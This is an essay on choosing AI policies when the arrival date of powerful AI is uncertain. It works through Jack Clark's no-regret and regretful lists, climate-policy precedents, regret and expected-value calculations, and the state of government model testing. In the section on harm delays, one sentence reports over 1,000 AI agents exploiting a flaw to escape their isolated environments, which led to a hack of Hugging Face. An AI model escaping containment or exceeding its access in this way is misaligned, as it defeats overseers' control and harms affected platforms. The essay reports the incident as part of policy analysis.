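# No-regret and regret-accepting policies in AI advocacy when timelines are uncertain

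## What is the choice between no-regret and regret-accepting AI policy?

People who advise governments on artificial intelligence have to recommend laws and spending without knowing when very capable systems will arrive or what harm they will do. No-regret policies are worth adopting whether such systems arrive in three years or fifteen. People who support a regret-accepting policy know that it is useful mainly if the systems arrive soon, and that if they arrive late, it will have cost money, slowed research or used up its supporters' credibility for little benefit.

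Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and then its head of policy, described roughly this choice in an essay in *Import AI 405*, the 24 March 2025 issue of his newsletter. He wrote that he expected powerful AI to arrive soon, probably within the presidential term that had just begun, and that he wanted to be more open about this belief but worried about acting on it. Everything he had recommended to governments so far would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived, but he was now considering measures that made sense only if it arrived soon.

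Anthropic had a fairly exact definition of "powerful AI". On 6 March Anthropic (2025) had sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan. Its public summary described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every interface open to a person working at a computer, reason on their own for hours or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. The company told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Clark, its head of policy, gave Politico the same dates that month, in an interview that the programmer Simon Willison excerpted on his blog. In the essay, writing for himself, he was more careful. He described a growing worry that the people with short timelines "might be right" and that "perhaps" such systems would come towards the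 end of 2026 or in 2027.

### Clark's two lists

The no-regret list had four entries. Clark had pushed for a third-party measurement ecosystem, in which organisations other than the developers can test what AI models do. He had encouraged governments to monitor the economy more closely to notice changes caused by AI. He had also argued for investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation, and for better security at the "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Each policy would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040, because each either builds institutions that can detect and handle technological change or gives companies the means to build and secure better technology.

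Clark had formed this preference earlier. He worked at OpenAI when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. In a 2024 essay on GPT-2, he wrote that people who forecast AI risks are often right that something will happen but poor at judging its timing, scale and severity. Willison quotes the passage, along with a warning that governments rarely give up powers they have gained. Someone who believes both claims will want policies that still make sense if the predicted date is wrong.

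Anthropic's advice to the White House was mostly of this kind too. The company asked for government teams able to test models for national security risks, closer cooperation on lab security, 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, better economic statistics, tighter export controls on chips, and faster adoption of AI inside government. As Anthropic summarised them, none of the six would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it.

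Clark's second list gave three examples of "regretful actions", measures that their backers would probably regret if powerful AI turned out to be far off.

The first was security at the frontier labs so strict that it would make life "extremely unpleasant and annoying" for the people working there. It would lower the chance that hackers or insiders steal a model. But Clark thought it would have serious downsides if timelines were long, because it would slow technological progress and because labs that found the rules too burdensome might later move away from strict security.

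He then discussed mandatory pre-deployment testing, a legal duty to have third parties test a model before its release. Companies were doing such testing voluntarily. A mandate would add friction to development and could provoke a backlash. Clark thought the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, had previewed such a backlash. The governor vetoed the bill.

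The last example was talking loudly about specific misuses of AI, and perhaps demonstrating them, in order to "break through" to policymakers. If the misuses did not occur, the advocate would look alarmist, and people would pay less attention to later warnings. Clark added that, whether timelines are short or long, a vivid account of a misuse may give someone the idea of carrying it out.

The two lists overlap. Lab security is on both, and so is outside testing, which appears once as a set of organisations worth building and once as a legal duty. A measure's place depends on how extensive it is and whether it is compulsory, so we can't say whether "lab security" is a no-regret policy without specifying how much security.

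The label "regretful" also covers downsides that arise in different circumstances. Warnings damage credibility only if the harm fails to come. Mandatory testing creates friction whenever a government imposes it, and Clark attached no condition about timelines when he called it "extremely costly". Whether timelines are short or long mostly affects how much benefit the testing brings.

### What Clark did and did not claim

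Between the two lists, Clark asked whether the no-regret measures would be enough if powerful AI came within about two years, and answered "almost certainly not!" He went through the three regretful actions and their drawbacks without recommending or rejecting any of them. He called the questions "incredibly challenging", said they had no obvious answers, and finished by asking for a wider and more candid discussion of the tradeoffs.

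Some readers nevertheless took the essay as an argument against regulation. This is understandable, because Clark gave a clause or two to the benefits of each regretful action and several sentences to its drawbacks, and he was a senior figure at a company that would have to comply with mandatory testing. But he did not write that governments should refrain from mandating tests, or that powerful AI was a long way off. His reasoning arguably supports regulation. If the no-regret list falls short in a world he thought increasingly likely, then an advocate who keeps to that list is also betting that there is more time.

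Clark's essay doesn't estimate the probability of arrival by 2027, the cost of testing or strict security, or how likely an early arrival would have to be before the regretful actions became worth taking. Without those quantities, he establishes that there is a tradeoff, but very little about which side of it any particular policy falls on. His public position later changed, and by September 2026 he was calling for common safety standards across the industry.

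### Timelines, and two simplified worlds

An AI timeline is most useful as a range of dates with a probability for each. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, but did not expect this in 2026. That leaves up to a 40% chance that it happens later or never, and a policy has to make sense in those cases too.

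Such estimates can change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave even odds that before 2029 a company would rather have AI researchers with no humans than the best human researchers with no AI. He was the most bullish member of his team. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the whole team, including Kokotajlo, now expected that milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. This second milestone is close to what Anthropic meant by powerful AI.

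Others read the evidence differently. Drawing on data about how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the systems manage far shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts looked especially reliable.

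The reasoning is simpler with only two cases: an early world, in which powerful AI arrives within a few years, and a late world, in which it takes a decade or more. Real forecasts also fall between these. Clark's own example of 2030 was only five years away when he wrote, which is not very late.

People far more alarmed than Clark was in 2025 face the same dilemma. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thinks that superintelligence in 2027 is a substantial possibility and that anyone who gives it a negligible chance is making a mistake. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

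### Who makes the case, and what they have to spend

AI policy advocacy means trying to persuade governments to adopt, change or drop rules and spending on AI. The White House request that Anthropic answered in March 2025 drew responses from a fair cross-section of advocates. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the respondents included the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group; and business groups such as the Business Roundtable.

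Some organisations are also concerned mainly with catastrophe. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Import AI 421*, Clark described a paper by its researchers on the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. Lifland and his co-authors also want a pause. In *Import AI 410*, Clark observed that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world. For them, nearly everything depends on the timeline, whereas it can matter much less to a business group that wants cheaper electricity.

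None of these groups can ask for everything. They have limited money to hire researchers and lobbyists, and someone drafting testing rules can't work on another proposal at the same time. Officials' attention is also limited. An official with dozens of submissions to read will take a few requests from each, so an extra demand partly competes with the group's other demands.

Credibility is harder to plan for. Willison, introducing the Politico interview, wrote that he tends to ignore statements with this much "future-facing hype", especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy. He made an exception because he knew and liked Clark's newsletter, but most officials don't have that reason to listen. In an interview for NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Clark complained that no third party can validate what the companies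 are saying. In the same report, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, countered that companies worried about their unreleased models need nobody's permission to slow down. Trump was blunter that week, denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI*.

The first item on the no-regret list, an outside body that measures AI systems, therefore has a second use. Besides informing governments, it would let advocates cite evidence that their own employers did not produce.

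Who bears the loss when a policy disappoints also matters. Society bears the burden of needless testing, while a false alarm makes its audience less likely to trust the advocate or anyone who later brings them a true warning. An advocate who thinks only about losing trust will be more timid than the public interest requires, but one who ignores that risk may have no audience left when a warning is needed.

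### Three uncertainties in one word

"Timelines" usually refers to the date when AI becomes able to do something. Policy also depends on two other quantities, which people who argue about timelines often don't state.

Some evidence on the capability date comes from a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which was reported in the same newsletter issue as Clark's essay. The best model at the time succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and the length of task that models could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that trend had continued, the length would have reached a little over three hours after a year. In 2026 Clark put it at around 12 hours for a model released about a year after the study. Progress was clearly faster than the trend, at least on METR's tasks, but Naam disputes whether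 that carries over to ordinary work.

The delay between a capability and the harm it causes also matters. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that took decades to spread through society. If they are right, even a capability that arrives early leaves a good deal of time before the harm. But some harm can also come before powerful AI exists. In 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exploited a software flaw to escape the environments meant to isolate them, and the episode ended in a hack of the software platform Hugging Face. Experiments had already shown that agents could escape this way, but "It was all academic then," Clark told NPR.

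The remaining quantity is how long it takes to pass a law or build an institution. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature can easily spend four years passing one statute and setting up the agency to enforce it.

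The three combine in a simple sum. Let *C* be the date on which a capability arrives, *H* the delay before serious harm, and *B* the time needed to build the safeguard. The latest date on which work can start is then

*C* + *H* − *B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a national testing office takes three years to set up and that harm follows capability by one year. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, work had to start by the end of 2025. If it arrives at the end of 2035, work can wait until the end of 2033. But if AI arrives at the end of 2027 and harm takes ten years to follow, as someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, the deadline moves to the end of 2034, a year later than in the 2035 case. And if the office takes eight years to set up instead of three, work must start by the end of 2028 even if AI arrives at the end of 2035 and harm follows a year later.

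Two advocates who agree on the capability date can therefore disagree by most of a decade about when a government has to begin. Ordinary policy work can reduce *B* more directly than the other two quantities. A working measurement body or a good economic survey, both on Clark's no-regret list, would shorten *B* for whatever law came next.

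## When does a policy count as "no regret"?

A no-regret policy, in Clark's sense, is one whose benefits exceed its costs in both the early world and the late one. A low-regret policy may lose in one of those worlds, but at most a little. "Robust" is a looser term for a policy that does acceptably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, but may do badly in a few.

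"No regret" here means no regret compared with doing nothing. In decision theory, following work that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1951, regret is the gap between the result of a choice in a given world and the result of the best available choice in that world. So a policy can be no-regret in Clark's sense and still have high regret in Savage's. If a family buys a cheap smoke alarm but no insurance, and the house burns down, the alarm was worth its price, but they will still wish they had bought the insurance.

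### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "no regret" became common in climate policy. On 30 January 1989, George H. W. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, spoke to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a new body that assesses climate research for governments. He said the world probably couldn't wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty. But he also wanted the first steps to make sense on their own merits, the Los Angeles Times reported in *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. The newspaper gave the example of energy efficiency, which would cut carbon dioxide emissions and also reduce American dependence on foreign oil.

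*Jan 30, 1989*, a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, traces the phrase "no regrets" to this speech, although the newspaper's report contains only the idea. By 1991 the phrase was a label for the administration's general approach. Gray and Rivkin's *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (1991), published in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, sets out Bush's international proposals.

Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, raised the main difficulty on the day Baker spoke. He thought efficiency was critically important but would not be enough. Fossil fuels supplied 80% to 85% of the world's energy, and their use in industrialised countries was projected to grow another 15% by 2000, whereas dealing with warming would take "substantial reductions". In 2025 Clark asked much the same question about his own no-regret list, and he also concluded that it would not be enough.

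*No Regrets Options*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, later defined the term more exactly. It counts a measure as no-regret if its net cost is negative, meaning that its side benefits are worth more than it costs. By convention, analysts leave out the benefit of avoiding climate damage, so a no-regret measure is worth taking even if warming turns out to be harmless. This test is close to asking whether an AI policy is worth having in the late world.

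The same IPCC text mentions a broader definition, closer to Savage's. Under it, a no-regret policy must also prove, in hindsight, not to have ruled out an even better option, for example by locking a country into one technology. The IPCC noted that the literature on cutting emissions had not taken up this definition.

Economists disagreed about whether no-regret measures existed. Models of the whole economy generally assumed it was already efficient, so any cut in emissions had to cost something. Studies of individual technologies assumed there was waste to eliminate and often found measures that paid for themselves. In its next assessment, the IPCC (2007) gave several reasons why such measures might exist, including market failures and side benefits that markets don't reward, such as cleaner air. These reasons also help explain why nobody has already taken the measures. The IPCC also warned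 that costing studies had usually left out some of the external costs and the costs of implementation.

Both points carry over to AI. If a policy has benefits in every world, its supporters should be able to explain why it hasn't already happened. For a body that tests AI models, a reasonable explanation is that everyone benefits from knowing what the models can do, so no single company has much reason to pay for the testing. The costs that studies tend to omit, such as staff time and the difficulty of getting agencies to cooperate, are probably a large part of the cost of building a new institution.

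### The complaint from Australia

Critics say that "no regrets" became a reason to do only what was already cheap, and Australia is their best example. *Australian climate change policy to 2015* (Talberg, Hui and Loynes, 2016), a chronology written for the country's parliament, describes how the government adopted a target in October 1990 of cutting emissions to 20% below their 1988 level by 2005, with a "no regrets" proviso that the cuts must not come at the expense of the economy. It calls the target "ineffectual" as a result. The national strategy that followed in December 1992 relied on measures that would harm neither the economy nor Australia's trade competitiveness.

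The results were poor. The Goulburn Post's *'We didn't know exactly what we needed to do'* describes cabinet papers from September 1994 advising that Australia was likely to achieve only 46% to 53% of its target. Two years later, the National Greenhouse Advisory Panel reviewed the strategy and found that it had "little if any effect" on coordinating policy within and between governments. With few exceptions, those governments had not considered greenhouse issues at all.

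The panel's finding is partly about bad administration, and a stricter strategy might have failed in the same way. But Bulkeley (2001), in *No regrets?*, identifies a problem with the principle itself. She argues that Australia reconciled its economic and environmental aims by steadily narrowing the scales at which it assessed costs and benefits. Very few climate policies pass a test that counts only near-term costs to domestic industry, but many would pass if it counted everyone's costs and benefits over fifty years.

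Opponents of emission controls also used the label. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. It proposed removing government interventions that hindered cleaner technology and called this a "no regrets" strategy, because it would help whether or not climate change was serious. The argument has the same form as Baker's, so the form doesn't settle whether a country should regulate more or less.

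The phrase later spread to climate adaptation, or preparing for the effects of warming. In *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, Preston, Mustelin and Maloney searched the literature from 2003 to 2012 and found 108 documents with "no regrets" or similar language. Of these, 71 endorsed the idea and only three were critical. Writers disagreed about what it meant. Some required only that a measure have side benefits, while others required net benefits under every future climate. They were also vague about whose regret they meant.

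Preston and colleagues doubt that many measures are no-regret, because any measure uses money and attention that could have gone elsewhere. They also think such measures are too small if adaptation is urgent, and that people may stop demanding more once the first measure is in place, a tendency psychologists call single-action bias. They still encourage no-regret measures, but conclude that successful adaptation may often require accepting "significant policy risk".

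A measure can also do harm that nobody notices at first. *The dynamics of vulnerability*, by Dilling, Daly and colleagues, reviewed the research on natural hazards and adaptation and argued that preparing for today's climate may not be enough to prepare for a changed one. CIRES's *Adaptation Policy* (2015) summarises two of their examples. Flood defences encouraged more people to live on flood plains, which put more people in danger if the defences failed. In Ghana, workers whose farming and fishing were at risk took up charcoal production, which degraded the forest and left their communities worse off. Both measures would have looked like no-regret policies to someone who assumed that people's behaviour would stay the same.

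### A worked example

The invented numbers below illustrate the difference between the two senses of regret. Each number is a policy's net benefit to society compared with doing nothing, in arbitrary units.

Building capacity, which means funding things like a public testing institute and better economic statistics, yields 20 in the early world and 10 in the late one. Mandatory testing yields 60 in the early world, where it prevents serious harm, and −15 in the late world, where it mostly slows development. For now, suppose a government can choose only one of these policies.

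| Policy | Payoff, early | Payoff, late | Regret, early | Regret, late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Build capacity | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Mandate testing | 60 | −15 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A policy's regret in each world is the best payoff available there minus the policy's own payoff. In the early world, the best payoff is 60, from testing, so capacity has a regret of 60 − 20 = 40. In the late world, the best payoff is 10, from capacity, so testing has a regret of 10 − (−15) = 25.

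Capacity is the only no-regret policy in the table, because it beats doing nothing in both worlds. It still has a regret of 40 in Savage's sense. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is testing, at 25.

Maximin, a different cautious rule, leads back to capacity, because people who follow it choose the policy whose worst payoff is highest, which is capacity at 10. The intuition behind "no regret" policies seems closer to maximin than to minimax regret. People with this intuition want never to end up worse off for having acted, and they give no weight to what they lose by acting too little.

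Neither rule uses the probability of the early world. Call that probability *p*. The expected payoffs are then

capacity: 20*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 10*p*

testing: 60*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 75*p* − 15.

The two expected payoffs are equal when 65*p* = 25, or when *p* is about 38%. Testing has the higher expected payoff above this probability, and capacity does below it.

### When a government can have both

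A government can usually both build capacity and mandate testing. If the payoffs add, the combination yields 80 in the early world and −5 in the late world. Adding testing to capacity then gains 60 if AI comes early and loses 15 if it comes late, so it is worth doing when 60*p* > 15(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 20%.

So the break-even probability falls from 38% to 20%, although nothing about testing has changed. At a probability of 30%, capacity alone has an expected payoff of 13 and testing alone 7.5, so an advocate who thinks only one is possible will drop testing, even though doing both has an expected payoff of 20.5. The minimax-regret rule also favours the combination when it is available, because its largest regret is only 15.

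The calculation generalises. If a measure gains *G* in the early world and loses *L* in the late world, then adding it is worthwhile when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the late-world loss from testing were 30 instead of 15, the break-even probability would be 33%. It would also be 33% if the loss stayed at 15 but the early-world gain were only 30.

The payoff from two policies together may not equal the sum of their separate payoffs. A testing mandate could achieve little if nobody is competent to carry out the tests, in which case building testing capacity makes the mandate more valuable. But a good public institute might persuade companies to submit their models voluntarily, and then a mandate would add less.

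Advocates treat such policies as rivals, probably in part because of how they label them. Calling each policy "no regret" or "regretful" invites people to choose between two lists, when it would be more useful to ask what each measure adds to the ones already in place. Some advocates also plan to ask for the easy measures first and the hard ones later. That is reasonable if the easy measures build support for the rest, but it can fail if single-action bias sets in or there isn't time for a second round.

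Political capital can make them true rivals. This is the goodwill and attention that an advocate can spend on winning support, and asking for a mandate may use up some of what the capacity bill needed. Suppose the capacity bill is certain to pass alone. If advocates ask for testing too, testing gains some chance of passing, but opponents of the mandate fight the whole package, and capacity becomes less likely to pass. Let *r* be the number of percentage points that capacity loses for each point that testing gains. With the same invented payoffs, asking for testing is worthwhile when

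*p* > (15 + 10*r*) / (75 − 10*r*).

When *r* is 0, asking for testing does not damage the capacity bill, and the break-even probability is 20%. The probability rises to 38% at *r* = 1, the same as if the government could have only one of the two, and to about 64% at *r* = 2. At *r* = 3 it reaches 100%, so even someone certain that powerful AI is about to arrive gains nothing by asking.

Two advocates can therefore agree about timelines and the merits of testing but disagree about whether to ask for it, because they have different guesses about how one legislature would react. That disagreement is worth stating openly, because an advocate who says "testing is a bad policy" may mean only that asking for testing this year would defeat the capacity bill, which may stop being true after an election.

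### How to choose without agreed probabilities

The break-even calculations use expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Businesses and governments commonly use this method. The IPCC (2007) cites a justification by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, who assumed that the probabilities are known and that people can spread their own risks through insurance and other markets.

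Powerful AI fits neither assumption well. Forecasters disagree about the probabilities, and a global catastrophe would hit insurers at the same time as everyone else.

This is the main objection to expected value, and a serious one, but break-even probabilities weaken it. If the threshold is 20%, an advocate doesn't need to know whether the chance of the early world is 45% or 60%. Declining to give a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because with the payoffs above, anyone who cares about expected payoffs and opposes adding testing to capacity is acting as though the early world has less than a 20% chance.

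Minimax regret seems attractive because it needs no probabilities. The main objection is that it ignores them even when people have them. In the first table, where the government can choose only one policy, the rule favors testing over capacity even if everyone agrees that the early world has a 1% chance. At that probability, the expected payoff is about −14 for testing and about 10 for capacity. When capacity and testing are the only options, the rule gives the same answer as assuming that the two worlds are equally likely, so it doesn't really do without probabilities, at least in this example.

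The rule's result also depends, strangely, on which options people happen to be considering. Suppose someone adds a crash programme to deregulate and deploy AI, which yields −50 in the early world and 60 in the late one. Nobody following the rule would choose it, since its maximum regret is 110. But it raises the best late-world payoff from 10 to 60, which raises the late-world regret of testing from 25 to 75 and that of capacity from 0 to 50. Capacity now has the lowest maximum regret, at 50, so the choice switches from testing to capacity. This is a practical weakness in politics, because opponents of a policy can always propose another option.

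Robust decision making, set out by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), is a more elaborate approach. An analyst starts with some candidate policies instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to test each policy under a very large number of combinations of assumptions, often measuring performance by regret. Then they look for the conditions under which a promising policy fails, change the policy to deal with them, and run the model again. Decision makers get a description of the conditions under which each policy would go badly, and they can argue about whether those conditions are likely.

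The invented numbers can illustrate this on a small scale. Suppose we know only that adding testing to capacity gains between 20 and 60 in the early world and loses between 5 and 30 in the late world. The break-even probability of the early world is then between 8% and 60%. Anyone who thinks the early world is more than 60% likely should support testing without waiting for better estimates of the payoffs, and anyone who thinks it is less than 8% likely should oppose it. For anyone whose estimate falls between the two, more research on the payoffs could change the answer.

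The main objection to robust decision making is that the result depends on which futures and models the analyst includes, and on what counts as doing well enough. If an analyst reports that a policy succeeds in 80% of simulated futures, readers will tend to treat that as a probability, which assumes that each simulated future is equally likely. Water planners can also use established models of rivers and reservoirs, but AI policy analysts have no comparable model of how a testing law affects the chance of a disaster. Their simulations would mostly reflect their own guesses, though they might still show which guesses matter.

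Planners can also look for robustness without running a model. Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) examines five methods for infrastructure, including choosing no-regret strategies, preferring reversible and flexible options, and buying safety margins in new investments. The Canadian report *Degrees of Change* separates "no-regret" options, which reduce risks from the present climate, from "low-regret" ones, which cost so little that people would hardly mind having paid for them unnecessarily. It also advises choosing reversible strategies.

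### When waiting is worth something

Reversibility matters because people learn more over time. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until they know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions that nobody can undo, such as developing a wild area. If a government preserves a valley this year, it can still flood it for a dam next year, but once it floods the valley, it can't restore it. So even a government that is indifferent to risk should build the dam now only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost by at least the option value it gives up.

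Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by building. The argument applies only when the investment is at least partly irreversible, its payoff is uncertain, and the firm can wait for more information.

Melbourne may show what happens when a government neglects this. The city's large water projects were based partly on long-term projections of declining rainfall. Preston and colleagues cite researchers who consider the projects maladaptive, meaning that they did more harm than good as a response to climate change. Preston and colleagues also warn against rushed decisions in general, and note that delaying some choices can preserve future opportunities.

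AI regulation, however, can involve irreversibility on both sides. Go back to adding a testing mandate to existing capacity, and suppose the early world has a 30% chance and that in two years everyone will know which world they are in. The expected payoff of a mandate now is

0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 15 = 7.5.

If the government waits and is in the late world, it never passes the law and loses nothing. In the early world, it passes the law two years late and gets only part of the benefit. If it still gets half, waiting is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9, and it should wait. If much of the harm happens in those two years and cannot be undone, so that it gets only a quarter, waiting is worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and it should act now.

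That assumes the mandate is permanent. Suppose instead that the government could repeal it after two years if it learned that AI was far off, and that this would limit the total late-world loss to 5. The expected payoff of acting now would rise to 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 5 = 14.5, well above the value of waiting, even if waiting preserves half the benefit.

So option value supports waiting when a regulation would be hard to undo, and acting when the harm from not regulating would be hard to undo. Clark's warning about governments holding on to new powers concerns irreversible regulation, while people who fear that AI could kill everyone are worried about irreversible harm. The argument that we should wait until we know more is incomplete unless it includes an estimate of what will happen during the wait.

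It also needs a reason to think useful information will arrive in time. If the first clear sign of the early world is powerful AI itself, a government gains very little by waiting for it. Building capacity helps, since an institute that measures AI systems could find out earlier which world it is in. When a decision about testing is pending, building capacity may be worth more than the 20 and 10 in the table, which cover only its direct benefits.

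A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, addresses the opposite problem by making a mandate easier to undo. This works only if the legislature is willing to let the law lapse.

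## Are the policies called "no regret" useful whenever AI arrives?

Clark published his list in March 2025. Judging by experience up to late 2026, all four policies still look worth having in modest amounts, whether AI arrives early or late. But investment in chips and electricity is a weaker example of a no-regret policy than Clark suggested, and the US government has been slow to pay for even a cheap policy like testing AI models.

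### Third-party measurement

An outside tester gets access to a model, often before its release, and tries to find out whether it could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does this testing. By late October 2026 the administration had renamed it CAISSI, with the last two letters standing for "Super Intelligence".

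Companies take part in CAISI's testing voluntarily. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff test models before and after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for these tests so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would block.

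Testing could give a government some warning if AI arrives early, and would still help people find faults in the products they use if it arrives late. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, said in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that many measures against catastrophic risks also make AI products more reliable and help with harms that are already happening.

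Testing is also cheap. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Estimates of the British institute's budget range from almost six to roughly ten times CAISI's. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) set out a request to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman whose bill would provide $20 million a year, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, recommends at least $84 million.

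If Congress spent $100 million a year for a decade and then learned that powerful AI was still far off, it would have wasted at most $1 billion, and probably much less, since the testing would have had other uses.

A bigger worry is that officials may ignore the results. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among White House and cabinet officials and that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on it. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and in June the administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments. Clark had hoped for institutions that could "see and deal with" the changes AI brings, but so far CAISI can only detect some of them.

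Some public work has continued. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of the company's partnership with the office. But the White House had still not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

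Private evaluators have gained more access to the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

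Embedded evaluators are especially useful in the early world, when the most dangerous model may be one a company uses internally but hasn't released. But companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out. The testing methods are also immature. Sayash Kapoor told the AP that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

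An imperfect test can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous and that each of these causes a disaster if its developer releases it without precautions. With no testing, developers take precautions with all 100, which prevents three quarters of the disasters and leaves 2.5 on average. Suppose developers then get a test that catches half of the dangerous models and gives no false alarms. If they withhold those five but drop their precautions for every model that passes, the other five cause five disasters, twice as many as with no testing. If they keep up their precautions, the average falls to 1.25.

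The main doubt about measurement is that if AI arrives early, the models that pass testing are more likely to include a dangerous one. I would still count measurement as no-regret if testers publish what they could not check and a pass doesn't excuse a company from other safeguards.

### Economic monitoring

Governments could also measure which firms use AI, what they use it for, and what happens to their hiring, wages and output. RePEc's *Report NEP-AIN-2026-08-24* (2026), a list of new economics papers on AI, includes a study of how organisations use ChatGPT and a Bank of Canada paper on survey evidence about firms' adoption of AI. Usage records from a product like ChatGPT can show in detail what its customers do with it, but they leave out firms that don't use it. Surveys can include those firms, but they depend on managers knowing how their staff use AI.

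AI companies may hold the most informative data. Fist and colleagues want them to disclose how their employment of human researchers is changing relative to their use of AI, how often people review the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. If AI is about to speed up its own development, these numbers should change before national employment statistics do. But Fist and colleagues oppose legally requiring disclosure, so companies could stop publishing whenever the numbers became embarrassing.

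Good data could change several decisions. If unemployment rose, a central bank would want to know whether AI was replacing workers or demand was weak, because lower interest rates are a better remedy for weak demand. A legislature could use the data to decide whether to extend unemployment benefits and which occupations a retraining scheme should cover. Governments make these decisions even if AI arrives late, and a few more survey questions cost very little.

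Economic monitoring data may come too late if AI arrives early. Suppose a statistics office surveys firms every quarter, publishes the results one quarter later, and reports a trend only after two consecutive quarters of change. The announcement then comes nine months after the change began. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows to about 2.4 times its initial length in that time. Employment data also would not help detect a planned biological attack. Economic monitoring is still a no-regret policy, but if AI arrives early, its benefit is probably small unless a government has decided beforehand how to respond.

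### Chips and electricity

Companies need chips to train and run AI models, and electricity to power the chips. Fist and colleagues cite a projection that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. By then, a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts.

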